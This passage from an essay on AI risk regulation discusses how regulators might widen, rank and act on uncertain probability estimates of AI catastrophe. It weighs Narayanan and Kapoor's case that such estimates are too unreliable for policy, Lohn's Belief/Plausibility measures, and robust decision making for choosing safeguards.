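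Testers can observe an ability directly, unlike a probability of 0.1%. But Touzet and colleagues point out that an ability is only one input to the risk. The same ability may be far more dangerous if ten thousand groups want to misuse it than if ten do. Tests can also understate an ability if testers have weaker tools or fewer attempts than later users.

The company still has to judge a probability when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, because that depends on how often they would fail and how much harm would follow. If it makes this judgement without numbers, it may be just as overconfident as an assessor who states a range, but an analyst will have no range to widen.

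The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers consider only the risk a model adds to what already exists, and warns that this can lead to "risk creep". Suppose a regulator accepts any new system that raises the odds of catastrophe by no more than a fifth over its predecessor. Thirteen increases of a fifth, each allowed by this rule, would take estimate B's central value from 0.1% to above 1%.

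### Using the ranges only to rank options

A regulator choosing between several systems or safeguards may only need to know which is least risky. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree about the expected damage per year and still rank three interventions in the same order. They consider the matching rankings a good sign, though these are weaker evidence if the models share assumptions.

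Applying the same inflation factor to every option preserves some rankings and can reverse others. The table assumes that all the central estimates are below 50% and that the distributions have the same shape on the log-odds scale.

| Ranking by | Options with equal odds factors | Options with different odds factors |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | Never changes | Never changes |
| Chance of exceeding a given limit | Never changes | Never changes |
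| Upper end | Never changes | Can reverse |
| Expected probability | Never changes | Can reverse |

Reversals in ranking happen when one option has a higher central estimate and another has a wider range. Estimates A and B switch order at an inflation factor of 1.92 when ranked by their upper ends, as already shown, and at about 2.1 when ranked by their expected probabilities. A regulator choosing between them on either measure would need to know the inflation factor more precisely than it can be estimated from the records.

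Ranking options by their chance of exceeding a limit is more stable. That chance depends on the distance from the central estimate to the limit, divided by the half-width. Widening every range by the same factor changes all these ratios in the same proportion, so the order stays the same. But the order does depend on which limit is used. Estimate A is more likely than estimate B to exceed a limit below about 7.7%, and less likely to exceed a higher one.

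All of this assumes that the same widening factor applies to every option, which may be wrong if the options differ in kind. If estimate A concerned a familiar type of software failure, an analyst might give it a factor of 1.5 and estimate B a factor of 4. The upper ends would then be 5.0% for A and 91% for B. With a factor of 1.5 for both, they would be 5.0% for A and 3.1% for B, so A would have the higher upper end.

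A ranking can help a regulator choose between safeguards even when the underlying model is incomplete. Participants in the workshop warned that many AI risk models cover only selected scenarios and so give a lower bound on the total risk. Such a model can't show that a system meets a limit, and ranking the options doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. If the regulator ranks by risk alone, refusing to release the system will usually come first, so the decision also has to account for the system's benefits.

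### The case against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They compare AI forecasts with probabilities that a forecaster could justify to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can use physical theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but no such theory covers technological progress and its governance.

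That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success in predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, and that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. A tournament would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of scoring the first forecaster higher under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

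These figures assume the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the random variation cancels out, and the logarithmic rule needs only about 100,000 questions. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Researchers could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration with an experiment like Atanasov's, but it wouldn't answer the objection that nothing comparable to AI catastrophe exists.

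That objection also applies to the widened range. If the 0.1% in estimate B has no basis, the range from 0.001% to 9.1% has no basis either.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because they think a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Nuclear and aviation regulators put the burden on the developer. Who bears the burden may matter more than the inflation factor, because if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, the side that has to prove its case will probably lose.

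### Two replies

One reply is that a decision to proceed also implies a judgement of the risk. Suppose a regulator values a system's benefits at one thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe. Approving the system after weighing the two makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.1%. A reader commenting on the essay similarly argued that if the estimates are so unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

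This reply shows that ignoring the estimates does not make a decision neutral, but it doesn't show that using them improves the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that a government's first duty is to justify restrictions to the people affected, regardless of the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

A widened range from 0.001% to 9.1% does not by itself rule out treating the risk as negligible, because the inflation procedure raised the upper end to 9.1% from the assessor's own 0.99%. The same procedure can make almost anything look worrying. Suppose someone puts the probability that aliens will land within ten years at one in a million, give or take a factor of 100. An inflation factor of 2 raises the upper end from 0.01% to about 1% without any new evidence about aliens.

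A high upper end therefore shows that the assessor's estimate is too uncertain to establish that the risk is negligible, but it is not evidence of danger. The better argument for taking estimate B seriously is its central value, which widening does not change. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a 0.1% chance means about eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. That argument depends on whether the assessor had good reasons for the 0.1%, which is the question Narayanan and Kapoor raise.

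### Separating evidence from ignorance

To obtain Belief and Plausibility, Lohn would have policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, in addition to asking for the probability. The answers give three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty of catastrophe (C), the certainty of no catastrophe (N), and the remaining ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N).

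For a probability of 0.1%, as in estimate B, Lohn gives the example C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5. Many other combinations produce the same probability:

| Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90.01% |

Neither Belief nor Plausibility works well against a 1% limit. Belief falls as ignorance grows, so a regulator who used it would favour systems that nobody understands. Plausibility rises with ignorance, and stays below 1% only if the assessor claims to be less than about 0.9% ignorant, which hardly anyone could honestly claim about AI.

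The numbers are more useful for deciding whether to look for evidence. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both give the assessment in Lohn's example. Under Dempster's rule, a standard method of combining such assessments, ignorance falls from 50% to 25% and Plausibility falls with it. With seven such experts, Plausibility would fall to about 0.8%. For experts who have all read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average. A regulator would therefore need to know where the experts got their evidence before paying for more opinions.

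Lohn acknowledges that different ways of combining the numbers can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, that Belief and Plausibility attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. An assessor who is overconfident about a range could be equally overconfident about I, and there is no comparable record to use in correcting it.

### Planning for several possible values

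Where uncertainty is deep, Jackson and colleagues propose running several risk models with different assumptions. If the models agree, the result deserves more confidence. If they disagree, the analyst can see which assumptions matter most. Weather forecasters weight their models by how well each has predicted past weather, but for AI catastrophe the weights would have to come from judgement. The workshop participants also wanted analysts to record each assumption and update the model when important evidence changes, such as when a much more capable system appears. In an undecided case, a regulator could likewise make a provisional decision and reopen it if important evidence changes.

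Ziosi and colleagues discuss robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. Its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested, but a simplified example shows how one could apply it to a widened range. Suppose a safeguard halves the odds of catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the safeguard. The table gives the safeguard's net benefit, in multiples of its cost, at four values from estimate B.

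| True probability | Net benefit of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| 0.001% (widened lower end) | −1.0 |
| 0.1% (central estimate) | −0.5 |
| 0.99% (stated upper end) | +3.9 |
| 9.1% (widened upper end) | +42 |

Adopting the safeguard wastes at most its cost, while leaving it out could forgo a benefit 42 times as large. A regulator who wants to avoid the larger mistake would adopt it, and would make the same choice using only the stated range. Unless the safeguard has other benefits, such as preventing ordinary misuse, it would still fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because it would not be worth its cost if the risk were negligible.

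If the safeguard cost 20 times as much, it would not be worth its cost anywhere in the stated range. At the widened upper end, however, leaving it out would forgo a net benefit of 23 in the original units, slightly more than the 20 that adopting it could waste. This comparison favors adopting the safeguard, but only because of the inflation factor, so the regulator should ask for better evidence before buying it.
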